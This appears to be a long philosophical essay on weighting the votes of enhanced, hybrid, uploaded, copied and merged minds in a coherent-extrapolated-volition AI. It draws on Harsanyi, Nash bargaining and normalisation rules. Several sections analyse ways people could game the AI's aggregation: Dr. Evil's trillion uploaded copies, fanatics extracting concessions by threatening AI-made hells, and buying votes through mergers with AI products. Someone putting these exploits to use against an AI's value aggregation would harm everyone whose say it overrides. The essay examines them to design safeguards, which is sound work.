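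Including every sentient being also makes weights more important. If insects are sentient and each has a whole vote, human votes would have almost no effect on the outcome. Kagan's levels could correct this, but only if the insects' level were extremely low. By a common estimate, about ten quintillion insects are alive, so even at a millionth of a vote each they would have more than 1,000 votes for every human.

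### When the excluded can object

An unmodified designer could apply Yudkowsky's reply to the hybrids by leaving them out of the first round and telling them that if they ought to have votes, extrapolated humans will realise it and let them in. In the usual example, that would leave 160 voters, and admitting the hybrids would take 81 votes. Even if all 60 enhanced people were in favour, 21 unmodified humans would have to join them, knowing that their own side would then lose by 110 to 100.

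Hybrids could also use the same argument to propose extrapolating only hybrids and trusting them to care about everybody else. Arbital concedes that the risks of making a mistake and of including terrible wishes would equally justify the AI's builders in extrapolating only themselves. On this account, animals differ from humans because they aren't sponsoring the project, allowing it to go ahead, or getting angry with people who try to take over the world. The page similarly leaves out intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe partly because they "aren't here to protest".

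The stroke patient is here to protest, and can write to the designers himself, so the reply fails for him.

His letter of protest is evidence about what he is. If he can read the designers' reasons for giving him 0.4 of a vote and explain what is wrong with them, he can be accountable for reasons, which is all that Buchanan requires for equal status. Equal status does not automatically bring an equal vote, but the designers could no longer justify the 0.4 by saying that he is less of a person. If the protest is read simply as a threat, it would earn him a vote only if the designers had something to fear from him, and they might not have much to fear from a few hybrids among billions of people.

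A hybrid too ill to write would be as entitled to a vote as the babies and uncontacted tribes in Arbital's version of extrapolated volition, who can't protest either.

Beings who don't exist yet are harder to accommodate. If the AI started before anyone had an implant, a man who later had a stroke would presumably keep the vote he already had. But if a child were born 20 years later with a partly artificial brain, nobody like her would have been there to object on her behalf. Moret's rule would give her a vote at birth. Arbital's rule extrapolates only people who are alive when the AI starts, so she and every unmodified child born that year would have to wait for the voters to admit them. The parents of the unmodified children would presumably vote to admit them, and would then have to decide whether the rule should cover the girl too.

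## Comparing strength of preference between unlike minds

The AI has to multiply whatever weight the designers choose for a girl with a partly artificial brain by the strength of her preferences. The examples so far have mostly assumed that everyone cares equally strongly. It is not obvious how the AI could check whether that is true of a woman with an edited memory, a man who reasons with an implant and their unmodified neighbours.

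### What choices reveal

The standard way to measure the strength of one person's preferences is to look at choices between gambles, a method John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Suppose the stroke patient likes B best and A least, with some outcome D in between. If he is indifferent between getting D for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of A, then D is seven tenths of the way from A to B. The AI can write his utilities for A, D and B as 0, 0.7 and 1, but 0, 7 and 10 or 20, 27 and 30 would represent his choices equally well.

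The patient's choices show how strong his preferences are relative to each other, but not relative to anyone else's. The economist Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that we cannot add people's utilities unless they are in the same units. The choice of zero point doesn't affect how outcomes rank, because adding 20 to all the patient's utilities raises the total for every outcome by the same amount.

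In a weighted sum, the unit does the same job as the weight:

w·u = (w/k)·(k·u)

A person's weight has meaning only once the units of their utilities are fixed. If the AI multiplies someone's utilities by k and divides their weight by k, every weighted total stays the same. A hybrid with a weight of 0.4 and utilities from 0 to 1 has the same influence as one with a weight of 1 and utilities from 0 to 0.4. A designer who says hybrids are four tenths human would build the same AI as one who says they are fully human but want things only 40% as strongly as other people.

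With the graded weights, A beats B by 100 to 68. B should have won if the partly human beings care more than about 1.47 times (100/68) as strongly as the AI assumed. Whole votes leave less room for error in this example, because B wins with them but should lose if the partly human beings care less than 0.91 times as strongly as the unmodified humans.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) gives the best-known argument for adding up weighted utilities. Its aggregation theorem has three conditions, as stated in Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. First, each person's ranking of gambles follows the axioms of expected utility theory. Second, the overall ranking, here the AI's, follows the same axioms. Third, if everyone thinks one gamble is at least as good as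 another, the AI must agree, and it must rank that gamble strictly higher if anyone strictly prefers it. An AI that meets these conditions has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for everyone.

A graph can show each outcome as a point, with an unmodified woman's utility on one axis and the stroke patient's on the other. If the AI is indifferent between two points, the axioms make it indifferent between either of them and any gamble on the two. Those gambles fill the straight line joining the points, so the AI's indifference lines are straight. The axioms also make them parallel. Their slope is the rate at which the AI trades her utility for his. The theorem proves that such a rate exists, but a rate of a million to one satisfies its conditions as well as any other.

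d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, get equal weights by adding a condition called anonymity, which says that swapping people's utilities leaves the outcome equally good. This makes sense only if the utilities are already on a common scale. Otherwise it is like swapping the readings of a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer and expecting the weather to be the same. A designer who wants hybrids to have 0.4 of a vote will reject anonymity, and one who accepts it still has to find the units.

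The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Two people might both feel that D is halfway between A and B, but the more cautious one will want better odds before risking D, so her choices will place it above halfway. If an implant made people calmer about risk, it would change their measured utilities even if they cared about A, B and D exactly as before. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" was too imprecise to pick out a separate quantity that gambles could fail to measure. But she accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted version of utilitarianism, which leaves the problem of comparing the patient with his neighbours unsolved.

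The conditions are also open to doubt. Some critics object to deferring to unanimous preferences between gambles, because people may agree only when some of them are misinformed. Extrapolation should largely remove that worry, since everyone would know the same facts. It would not answer an objection by the economist Peter Diamond. If two hybrids need a spare part and there is only one, a weighted sum can't rank tossing a coin for the part above giving it to one of them outright, though many people would think the coin toss fairer.

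### Rules for an equal say

If people's choices don't determine a common unit for strength of preference, the designers can adopt a rule that sets one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare several such rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Their examples are mostly rival moral theories, but the same mathematics applies to people.

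*Range normalisation* gives everyone's worst option a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. *Variance normalisation* divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so everyone's scores have the same variance. The two rules agree when A and B are the only options, but can give different results when there are more.

Suppose there are ten options. The unmodified humans score five of them at 1 and the other five at 0. The enhanced people and hybrids score one of the options the humans rejected at 1 and everything else at 0. Range normalisation leaves these scores unchanged, and each of the humans' five favourites beats the option favoured by the enhanced people and hybrids by 100 to 68.

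Under variance normalisation, the unmodified humans' average score is 0.5 and every option is 0.5 away from it, so their standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing by this turns each 1 into a 2, for a total of 200. The others' average is 0.1 and their standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so dividing by this turns each 1 into 3.33. Their total weight is 68, which gives their favourite a total of 227, so it wins.

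Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also introduce two less familiar rules. One equalises the average gap between two options, and the other equalises the average distance from the median option.

| What the rule equalises | Each of the humans' favourites | The others' favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 | 68 |
| Variance | 200 | 227 |
| Average gap between two options | 200 | 378 |
| Average distance from the median | 200 | 680 |

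Depending on the rule, the others' favourite gets from 0.68 to 3.4 times the support of each of the humans' favourites. Replacing the graded weights with whole votes would raise the 0.68 only to 1.1, so the choice of rule can matter more than the weights.

Range normalisation uses only the two extremes of a person's preferences. To show what can go wrong, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying to him. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones, and 1% in a theory that divides acts only into permitted and forbidden. After range normalisation, lying is as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001%. Applied to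 voters, the same rule would favour people who rate every option as either entirely good or entirely bad.

The three philosophers tentatively prefer variance normalisation, and give two arguments for it. First, someone indifferent between all the options has no influence on the result, so one can measure a person's say by how far their scores are from total indifference. If one plots the scores as a point in space, with one dimension per option, ordinary straight-line distance leads to equal variance, but other distance measures lead to equal range or to the median rule. Second, one can measure a person's say by how much a small increase in their weight would be expected to improve the result by their own standards. This also leads to equal variance, but counting only the chance of changing the result leads to equal average gaps.

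All these rules except range normalisation are sensitive to how the options are listed. Suppose the AI splits the others' favourite into two versions that differ only in the colour of the street signs, making eleven options. Under variance normalisation the humans' favourites now win by 201 to 176, although nobody's wishes have changed.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would set each person's scale once, over every choice that might ever come up, with more probable choices counting for more. This allows some choices to matter more to a person than others. They say that everyone's scale would have to use the same probabilities. In CEV these would presumably be the AI's starting assumptions, so whoever programmed those assumptions would help to set everybody's units.

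People might also try to exploit the rule by misstating their preferences. According to *Comparing Utilities*, variance normalisation gives voters no reason to do this if they agree on how likely the outcomes are. But *Intertheoretic utility comparison* holds that any normalisation that respects unanimity is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one party a dictator. Lying would be less of a problem for CEV, because the AI would model people's minds instead of asking them what they want.

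### The thermostat's vote

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* objects that equal-say rules ignore how complex a mind is. In a thin sense, a digital thermostat prefers 20 degrees to any other temperature. If that counts as a preference, an equal-say rule may treat it as equal in strength to a person's wish to stay alive.

Fractional votes answer this well. Normalisation fixes the size of a full say, and w determines what fraction of it each being gets. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord treat moral theories in the same way, using credence in place of w. The designers can give the thermostat a w of 0, but they need to justify it, for example by its inability to feel or reason. On this reading, a weight of 0.4 has a definite meaning, 40% of an unmodified human's say.

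The paper's second objection is that these rules ignore emotion, which is one of the main ways we judge how much somebody wants something. Imagine a hybrid whose implant has dulled his feelings. He slightly prefers B to A and cares even less about anything else. Normalisation scales this faint preference up until it is as strong as a grieving mother's dearest wish, which is plainly wrong as a measure of how much he cares. But Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that one can normalise for fairness while admitting that some people's preferences really are stronger. Ordinary elections similarly give the apathetic the same vote as the passionate.

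This kind of fairness departs from Yudkowsky's proposal, which gives strong feelings more weight. Someone who cared intensely about one thing could still have a large effect on it, but caring intensely about everything would give them no more influence than the placid hybrid. The rules also mostly prevent anyone from becoming a super-beneficiary just by having extremely strong preferences.

The same paper also objects that powerful people might not accept an equal say, since they could do well without any agreement. It suggests setting weights by bargaining power, but acknowledges that this comes close to "might makes right". Bargaining would also give no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable even if the vulnerable have no power.

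### Shared ancestry and memory

Designers who want to measure strength of preference, instead of equalising it by rule, need evidence about other minds. Harsanyi thought we have some. On his account, the same psychological laws determine how much satisfaction anyone gets from a given situation, and people respond differently only because they differ in things such as genes, education and experience. We know these laws poorly and make our worst mistakes about people whose backgrounds are very unlike our own, but Harsanyi insists that our judgments can be meaningful even when they are mistaken.

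Shared ancestry helps as long as the same laws apply. They probably apply to the enhanced woman, whose brain is biological and whose edited genes are one more fact to take into account. They may not apply to the half of the stroke patient's thinking that happens in a machine. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) mentions hormones and other blood chemicals as crude measures of happiness and stress. These would still partly work on the patient but might miss whatever the implant contributes.

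Harsanyi thought some comparisons might be impossible even among ordinary people. If a group claimed to get great pleasure from a very obscure kind of abstract art that he couldn't enjoy despite his best efforts, he might have no way to tell whether they were deceiving themselves. He found it reassuring that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. The choice between A and B could be one that does, for example if B were a future built around music that only people with the enhanced woman's memory could follow.

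Memory can also provide evidence. Pivato argues that people already compare different minds when they look back on their own lives, as when someone says that she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager. The stroke patient remembers living without an implant, so he can say that he wants B about as much as he once wanted to become a father. That compares his present wish with one his neighbours could understand in the usual way. The enhanced woman has no unenhanced past to remember, because her parents had her genes edited before she was born. The patient may therefore be easier to compare with unmodified humans than she is, even though half of his thinking happens in a machine. However, his memories are good evidence only if the implant has not altered them.

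Other people might supply the link that the woman lacks. Someone who enhanced their memory as an adult could compare their old self with their new one, and might understand her better than most unmodified people do. Pivato examines chains of such comparisons, in which each mind compares itself only with similar ones.

Local comparisons can contradict each other when chained together. Suppose four kinds of mind form a ring, and each can compare itself only with its two neighbours. The first kind at a welfare score of 9 seems no better off than the second at 8, the second at 8 no better off than the third at 7, and the third at 7 no better off than the fourth at 6. If the fourth at 6 then seems no better off than the first at 5, the first kind is no better off at 9 than at 5, which is absurd. Pivato proves that this can't happen if the local comparisons are suitably consistent and one can shrink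 any such ring to nothing by repeatedly removing a kind of mind whose neighbours can compare themselves directly.

Errors may still build up along a chain. In one of Pivato's models, the possible difference between two people's scales grows exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Suppose the scales could differ by 10% at each step, and all the enhanced people and hybrids are four steps away from the unmodified humans. Their preferences could then be up to 1.1⁴, or 1.46, times as strong as they seem. This is just below 1.47, so A wins with the graded weights whatever the true scale. At five steps, their preferences could be up to 1.61 times as strong as they seem, and the designers can't tell which outcome should win.

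Pivato's approach builds on Sen's idea that rough comparisons are enough for some decisions. We don't need an exact scale to know whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Rough comparisons are much less likely to settle a dispute as close as the one between A and B.

One could also ask people whether they would rather be an unmodified human under outcome B or a hybrid under outcome A. Economists call the answers *extended preferences*, because they cover who one is as well as what happens. An unmodified judge and a hybrid judge might well answer differently, so somebody would have to combine their answers. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that combining them runs into a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of voting rules. They recommend dropping Arrow's requirement that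 the ranking of two alternatives depend only on how people rank those two. Variance normalisation also violates that requirement, as the street signs example showed.

### Bargaining without a common scale

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining in 1950 that needs no common scale. Its weighted version chooses the outcome with the highest value of

N(x) = Π (uᵢ(x) − dᵢ)^wᵢ

The symbol Π means that the terms for all the people are multiplied together. Here dᵢ is how well person i would do if the bargaining failed (the *disagreement point*), and the rule considers only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than that. The weight is now an exponent. If the AI measured all 50 hybrids' utilities in units a tenth the size, the numbers for their gains would be ten times as large. This would multiply N by 10^(50 × 0.4), or 10²⁰, for every outcome, so the same outcome would win. The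 exponents of people who act together add up, so a merged being's bargaining strength would depend on whether it kept the exponents of the people who merged into it.

Suppose the AI can hold a lottery between A and B, and everyone would get 0 if the bargaining failed. If p is the chance of B, then N = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ × p⁶⁸, which is highest when p is 68/168, or about 40%. The enhanced people and hybrids get a substantial chance of winning, whereas they lost outright under the weighted sum.

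Nash's rule still compares people in a sense. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes it as a "collective normalisation", meaning that it sets each person's scale using everyone's preferences together. In this lottery the unmodified humans expect to gain 0.595 each and the others 0.405. The rule acts like a weighted sum that multiplies the others' preferences by 0.595/0.405, or 1.47, which is exactly the factor that makes A and B tie.

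The disagreement point, which is what each group gets if bargaining fails, can matter more than the weights. Suppose the unmodified humans would get half of what they want, because they own most of the factories, and the others would get nothing. With the graded weights, B's chance then falls from 40% to 20%, and giving everyone a whole vote raises it only to 26%.

Failure is hard to define when the AI will be built anyway. If failure means that people keep their present wealth and weapons, the rule favors the strong. A lottery that makes one person dictator seems fairer, since everyone gets the same chance, or a chance in proportion to their weight.

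### How a small minority could take everything

As Yudkowsky conceded, such a lottery lets a few people who want a hell for everyone else demand the whole future in exchange for giving up that hell. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) examines a version of CEV in which each person has a delegate in a parliament that votes on which AI to build next. As in Newberry and Ord's parliament, the delegates have to bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome.

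Cederborg's fanatics will give up the worst punishment the AI can devise only if most of the other delegates join them in voting for a lesser one. The lesser punishment could be as appalling as they like, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each victim to care about and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

Reducing the fanatics' weight does little to prevent this. Suppose there are 99 ordinary people with whole votes and one fanatic with a weight of w, and the fanatic's hell is K times as bad for the others as the best future is good. To each of the 99, the lottery is worth

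(99 − wK) / (99 + w)

This falls to zero when K is 99/w, at which point the others would give up everything. K is then 99 for a whole vote, about 250 if w is 0.4, and 99,000 if w is 0.001. A superintelligent AI could probably think of a hell that bad.

In a bargain that starts from a lottery, a tiny weight does not limit what a fanatic can demand. Giving a tiny weight to beings whose status is uncertain could therefore do harm, though some designers may assume it can't. There is no particular reason to expect hybrids or enhanced people to be fanatics, but any group of billions will probably include a few.

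Range normalisation creates a similar danger in the weighted sum. With a K of 100, the ordinary people's scale runs from −100 to 1, so the difference between the best future and getting nothing is only 1/101 of the scale. If the 99 of them surrendered the future to avoid hell, their total loss would be 99/101, or 0.98. A fanatic with a whole vote could outweigh this if he liked their surrender at least 99% as much as he would like hell. With a K of 1,000, their total loss would be only 0.099, and he could outweigh it by liking their surrender a tenth as much as hell. He would not have to threaten anyone, because including hell among the options is enough to shrink the weight of everything else the others want.

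A better disagreement point would remove the fanatic's leverage. If the AI did nothing when bargaining failed, hell would be worse than failure for 99 people, so Nash's rule would exclude it. Suppose the remaining options were the best future and the surrender, each worth 1 to the side that wanted it and 0 to the other. With a whole vote, the fanatic would get a 1% chance of the surrender; with a weight of 0.4, he would get a 0.4% chance. A small weight would then limit his influence, as the designers intended.

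Cederborg instead proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless it came from concern for that person's well-being or the person approved of the AI considering it. The fanatics' wishes would fail both tests. Cederborg argues that any AI that simply does what a group wants, including every version of CEV, leaves each member with practically no control over what the rest want done to him, and that this is a decisive reason not to launch one. An AI that followed the new rule would no longer simply do what a group wants. Dropping the lottery alone would not be enough, because a narrow majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

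The rule would protect a hybrid whatever the weight of his vote, but it has a gap. Some people may sincerely believe that the stroke patient would be happier without his implant, and their wish to remove it would count as concern for his well-being. The designers could close the gap by requiring his approval in every case. The AI would then need his approval even to count other people's wish that it save him from a fire, but he would presumably give it.

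## Copying, merging and the incentives that weights create

So far the weights have varied while the population has stayed the same. But people who know how the AI will count them may change themselves, or their number, before the count.

In Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a story set in 2045, Dr. Evil is losing a race to build the first machine intelligence, and his rivals will run CEV in a week. He can upload his brain, but the upload is too slow to compete with their AI. He then realises that if CEV gives every human equal weight and uploads count as human, he could make a trillion copies of himself, which would leave the seven billion other people with about 0.7% of the vote.

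He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical copies compress into a file not much larger than one copy. In case the AI counts identical copies as one person, he gives each copy a unique experience before archiving it. The copies still have almost everything in common, so all trillion barely fit.

Some commenters thought the plan would defeat itself, because every copy would want to rule and would have to outvote all the others. That is true if Dr. Evil wants to rule personally, but if he wants the universe to be a certain way, whoever arranges it, the copies all agree. Another commenter hoped that extrapolation would make him kinder, and someone replied that a designer should assume he would still be evil after long reflection.

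The problem can also arise by accident. A commenter imagined a scientist who knows nothing about CEV and copies herself into trillions of branches, each testing a different hypothesis, planning to merge or discard them when one finds the answer. If the AI happened to start while those copies existed, their votes would decide the future.

### Discounts for copies

One commenter proposed counting people by their hours of unique experience. If Dr. Evil has lived for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, a copy with one hour of its own would count as 1/300,000 of a person. Ten trillion such copies would count as about 33 million people, though the commenter thought they would still overwhelm everyone else. To match seven billion people, Dr. Evil would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ copies (7 × 10⁹ × 300,000).

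That is 210 times the commenter's figure, but Dr. Evil can offset the discount by running the copies for longer. Ten trillion copies running for 210 hours each, or less than nine days, would be enough. The rule would also give odd results if the AI applied it to ordinary people. A woman of 68 would have twice the vote of a man of 34, and a baby would have almost none.

The same commenter then suggested shrinking each further copy tenfold. Dr. Evil's wish to destroy the world would count as 1, his first copy's as 1/10, the next copy's as 1/100, and so on. However many copies he made, the total could not exceed

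1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 10/9

This stops him completely, but the AI has to identify which voters to treat as copies. If it discounts only minds with identical wishes, Dr. Evil can give each copy a different favourite colour and get a trillion whole votes. If it discounts everyone who shares a particular goal, honest majorities lose votes too. Seven billion people who wanted the world to survive would have 1.11 votes between them, against 1 for a single person who wanted to destroy it.

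Discounting by ancestry would avoid this, because nobody would lose voting weight for agreeing with a stranger. But another commenter asked whether identical twins who grew up together should count for less than two unrelated people. Applying the tenfold rule to twins would require deciding which one was the copy, and would give them 1.1 votes between them.

Another proposal was to weight people by how much computing their minds were expected to do in the future, so that archived copies nobody meant to run would count for nothing. The commenter who suggested this admitted that it would favour people who could afford more computing power.

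Another proposal was to give a mind less weight the more information it takes to find it in the computer. If each extra bit halves the weight, and picking out one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits, then each copy would count for about a trillionth of a person, and all of them together for about one. Somebody objected that people could then get more weight by turning themselves into simpler beings with similar wishes. They would risk their sanity by doing this, since it would be hard to check how similar the wishes were.

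### One vote among all the copies

Making copies share a vote, as *3. Uploading* proposes, is an easier way to reach a total of one. A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 LessWrong discussion about democracy among uploads, suggests that anyone who makes a copy split their voting power with it, so that the total never changes. If copies start with the political opinions of their original, an election result could change only when somebody changed their mind.

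Under *conservation of weight*, Dr. Evil and his trillion copies would have one vote between them, and so would the scientist and her branches. The AI would need to know where each copy came from, but not how much it had changed or what its maker intended.

Conservation also removes the incentive to divide temporarily. A comment under Wei Dai's story recalls an old puzzle in which three people are sharing a pie and one of them, Zaire, splits himself in half. Each of the four people now gets a quarter, and Zaire's halves then merge again, leaving him with half the pie. If each half had inherited half of his original share, he would have ended up with a third, the same as without splitting.

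The designers can conserve voting power by dividing a person's vote among their copies, without also dividing welfare rights, because people can live with a fraction of a vote but may not be able to live on a fraction of an income. One participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested that anyone who made an illegal copy should forfeit their own rights, including their property, to the copy. Another replied that an upload and its copy are equally the original. If somebody made 100 copies before the police arrived, each might get a hundredth of the property and of any guaranteed minimum income, which could be too little to survive on.

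But making copies share one vote can still be unfair. Schwitzgebel describes a being that divides and merges at will. It is one individual on Monday and divides on Tuesday into a thousand, who do various jobs. On Wednesday they recombine into someone who remembers everything they did. On Thursday it divides into a thousand again, but this time 200 of them go off to lead separate lives. If every copy gets a full vote, the being can divide just before an election and choose the winner. If all the copies share one vote, the 200 get a thousandth each. They can accept that or merge back into the others, which might be like dying.

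Twenty years later, the 200 copies might have different friends, jobs and opinions, and it would be hard to tell any of them that they still counted as a thousandth of a citizen. Some participants in *Ideas wanted* would therefore give copies full votes after a waiting period, just as children have to wait before they can vote. Others pointed out that people could design copies that never diverged. One participant thought a test of divergence would be too easy to cheat.

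A waiting period would at least prevent people from copying themselves just before a vote and merging straight afterwards. Waiting works fairly well for children because they take 18 years to bring up and may still vote against their parents. But if a copy could earn a full vote in a year and would reliably agree with its maker, Dr. Evil could get around the wait by starting a year earlier.

### How many minds are there?

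One could also count minds directly and give each a vote, but the number of minds may not be a whole number. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. Torturing someone might even be harmless if an exact duplicate of their suffering brain existed in a distant galaxy, as one probably does if the universe is infinite.

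Bostrom then imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires. An engineer slices every wire lengthwise with a sheet of insulation, does the same to the other components, and pulls the two halves apart. There are now two computers running the same mind. He thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because the halves could then respond separately if they received different inputs.

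The engineer could add the insulation gradually in two ways. If the engineer insulated one component after another, a stretch of circuit large enough to have its own experiences would at some point separate, so part of the original experience would exist twice. Or the engineer could put a leaky sheet through the whole computer and slowly make it less leaky, so that no part would separate before any other. Bostrom suggests that there could be, for instance, 1.78 identical experiences at some stage.

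Fractions of an experience are possible too. Suppose a computer's parts follow their rules only with a certain probability, but by luck they all work correctly while it runs a conscious program. Bostrom thinks the computer might then have 0.85 of an experience. The experience would feel exactly as it would on a reliable machine, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache.

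In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) also argue that the number of conscious subjects need not be a determinate whole number. Suppose consciousness consists in making information available throughout the brain, and a brain has two clusters of processes. Some information reaches both clusters and some reaches only one. They doubt that such a brain must contain exactly one subject or exactly two. They distinguish cases with an exact fraction, such as 0.3589 of a subject, from cases where no number is correct. A designer could use the fraction as a weight in the first kind of case, but would have no correct number to use in the second.

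These arguments might apply to the two sisters, whose brains could have contained some fractional number of minds while they were joining together. But they are a poor basis for votes, because a change in an upload's hardware could change its vote without giving the AI any new information about what the upload wants. An upload could go from one vote to two by paying an engineer to slice its wires, without gaining any new wish or thought. An upload on cheap, unreliable chips might have only 0.85 of a vote without ever noticing.

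### Weights that add up

To see which weights are neutral to splitting and merging, suppose the designers measure each being's size, m, in some way. They might measure its computing power or the number of people who merged to form it. If two beings of sizes a and b merge, neutrality requires

w(a + b) = w(a) + w(b)

A being of size 4 must therefore have four times the weight of a being of size 1, and a being of size ½ must have half the weight. As long as no weight is negative, the only rule that works for every size is w = cm, with the same constant c for everybody. Anything else rewards one or the other:

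| Weight of a being of size m | Four beings of size 1, in total | One being of size 4 | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| √m | 4 | 2 | Splitting |
| m | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| m² | 4 | 16 | Merging |

Besides adding up, m must be something people cannot acquire more of. Computing power adds up, but it is for sale. A participant in *Ideas wanted* asked whether an upload running at ten times normal speed should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year term of government would feel like 40 years to it. Someone replied that this roughly means more power for the rich if uploads can turn money into speed. Conservation avoids this by making m the vote itself, which people can only inherit or divide.

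Weighting by biological share fails for a different reason, which is that merging two beings averages their shares instead of adding them. Suppose a woman with a weight of 1 merges with an AI system that has a weight of 0, and half of the combined being's thinking is biological. Conservation requires the being to have a weight of 1 + 0 = 1, but its biological share gives it only 0.5. The woman would lose half a vote by merging and could regain it by separating.

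The table compares how three rules treat the same changes, assuming that an upload counts as a mind and that two people merge by joining their brains through living tissue.

| Rule | A person adds an upload of themselves | Two people merge | A person moves half their thinking into a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Biological share | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0.5 |
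| Conservation | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Biological weights clearly succeed against Dr. Evil, because his uploads contain no living tissue and so have no votes. But they would also take away the vote of somebody who had uploaded because her body was dying.

The sisters keep both their votes only under conservation. Chan, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason for treating mergers this way, though in a discussion of welfare, not votes. If everybody merged into a single mind that then suffered terribly, simply adding up experiences would count one sufferer, however many people had merged. Chan thinks it matters that many people were heading for that future, and would weight each future experience by how likely each present mind is to continue into it. When a mind splits into two equally likely branches, each branch gets half its weight, and when two minds merge, the merged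 mind gets the weight of both.

Conservation has its own weakness because merging can transfer votes. In the earlier population of 210 with whole votes, B wins by 110 to 100. Suppose an AI system with no vote wants A and merges with six of B's supporters, and each combined being wants A. The total is still 210, but A now wins by 106 to 104. A company that could not legally buy votes might offer to pay off poor people's debts if they merged with its product.

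The designers could respond by extrapolating each person from what they wanted before merging with a machine. That would be unfair to somebody who merged years ago and has sincerely changed their mind since. But if the designers extrapolated the combined being instead, the AI would have to judge whether a change of mind was the person's own or the machine's doing.

### When two bargain as one

Merging can also leave people worse off if the AI makes the voters bargain. Suppose three people must agree on how to divide a pie, each gets nothing if they fail, and none has an advantage over the others. Under Nash's rule, each gets a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one person, each of the two remaining parties gets half, so the merged pair's combined share falls from two thirds to one half. This is the *joint-bargaining paradox*, which Harsanyi described in 1977.

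Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, study a rule with the same effect. It gives each person the weight 1/(pc), where p is the number of groups and c is the number of people in that person's group. Here there are two groups, so the person on his own gets 1/(2 × 1) = ½, and each of the other two gets 1/(2 × 2) = ¼. They show that several solutions from different parts of game theory lead to this rule, so the paradox is not specific to one formula.

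Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of rules in which a group of c people has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α ≥ 0. When α is 0, every group has the same power and the merged pair gets half the pie. When α is 1, the pair gets two thirds, as it did before merging. When α is 2, it gets four fifths, so everybody has a reason to merge. Only α = 1 is neutral, for the same reason that only w = cm was neutral in the weighted sum. If the AI used weighted Nash bargaining, it would therefore have to let the sisters keep both their exponents.

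The paradox also depends on making the pair act as one. It disappears in *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions*, where everyone who joins a coalition keeps the same chance to make proposals as before. That rule could help two allies who sign an agreement, but not the sisters, because they can no longer make proposals separately.

Allies may gain by bargaining together. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example with one person who values money in proportion to its amount and two who value each extra dollar less than the last. Bargaining separately, the two get half the money between them. If they send a single representative with preferences like their own, they get only a third. But they can sign a contract that shares their winnings so that one of them gains more from each extra dollar than from the one before. This makes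 him a tougher negotiator, and the pair then get two thirds.

Hybrids might not need the contract, since adjusting an implant could directly make its owner a tougher negotiator. In Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining*, two groups negotiate a deal that each must ratify by an internal vote. The total a group gets rises with the majority it requires and does not depend on its size. Fifty hybrids who required near-unanimity could therefore get more in total than 100 unmodified humans who decided by simple majority.

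### Who gains from staying unmodified

Weights that fall with modification give people a reason to avoid being modified. With the graded weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.4, a child whose parents edit a serious hereditary disease out of her genes might lose a fifth of her vote, and a stroke patient who accepts an implant loses three fifths of his.

For most individuals this is a weak reason. Among eight billion voters, no sensible person would go without speech for life to save three fifths of a vote. But groups that vote together have more at stake. Suppose 100 unmodified humans split 52 to 48 on a question. If seven of the 52 get implants, their side falls to 45 + 7 × 0.4 = 47.8 and loses. The majority's leaders would have a reason to discourage implants, and a sick member might find it hard to ignore them.

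The minority has the opposite incentive. It could win the vote by opening a free clinic in its opponents' districts and performing seven operations. Killing five opponents would also work, and a commenter on Wei Dai's story pointed out that Dr. Evil's simplest plan is to kill everyone who disagrees with him. Unlike killing, the clinic would be legal, and its patients would be grateful. People with fewer scruples could modify their opponents without their consent.

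People who want an enhancement could delay it until the AI has counted them. Waiting is harmless if they want a better memory and the count is next month, but it is much worse for the schoolteacher with the slow brain disease, who needs new neurons every month. If nobody knows when the count will be, cautious people might wait for years.

Others could try to hide their implants. The AI would probably notice an implant when it modelled their minds, but it may depend partly on scans and medical records, and people who feared losing part of their vote might avoid doctors or use unlicensed surgeons. Anyone who succeeded would keep a whole vote, while the patient who told the truth would have 0.4.

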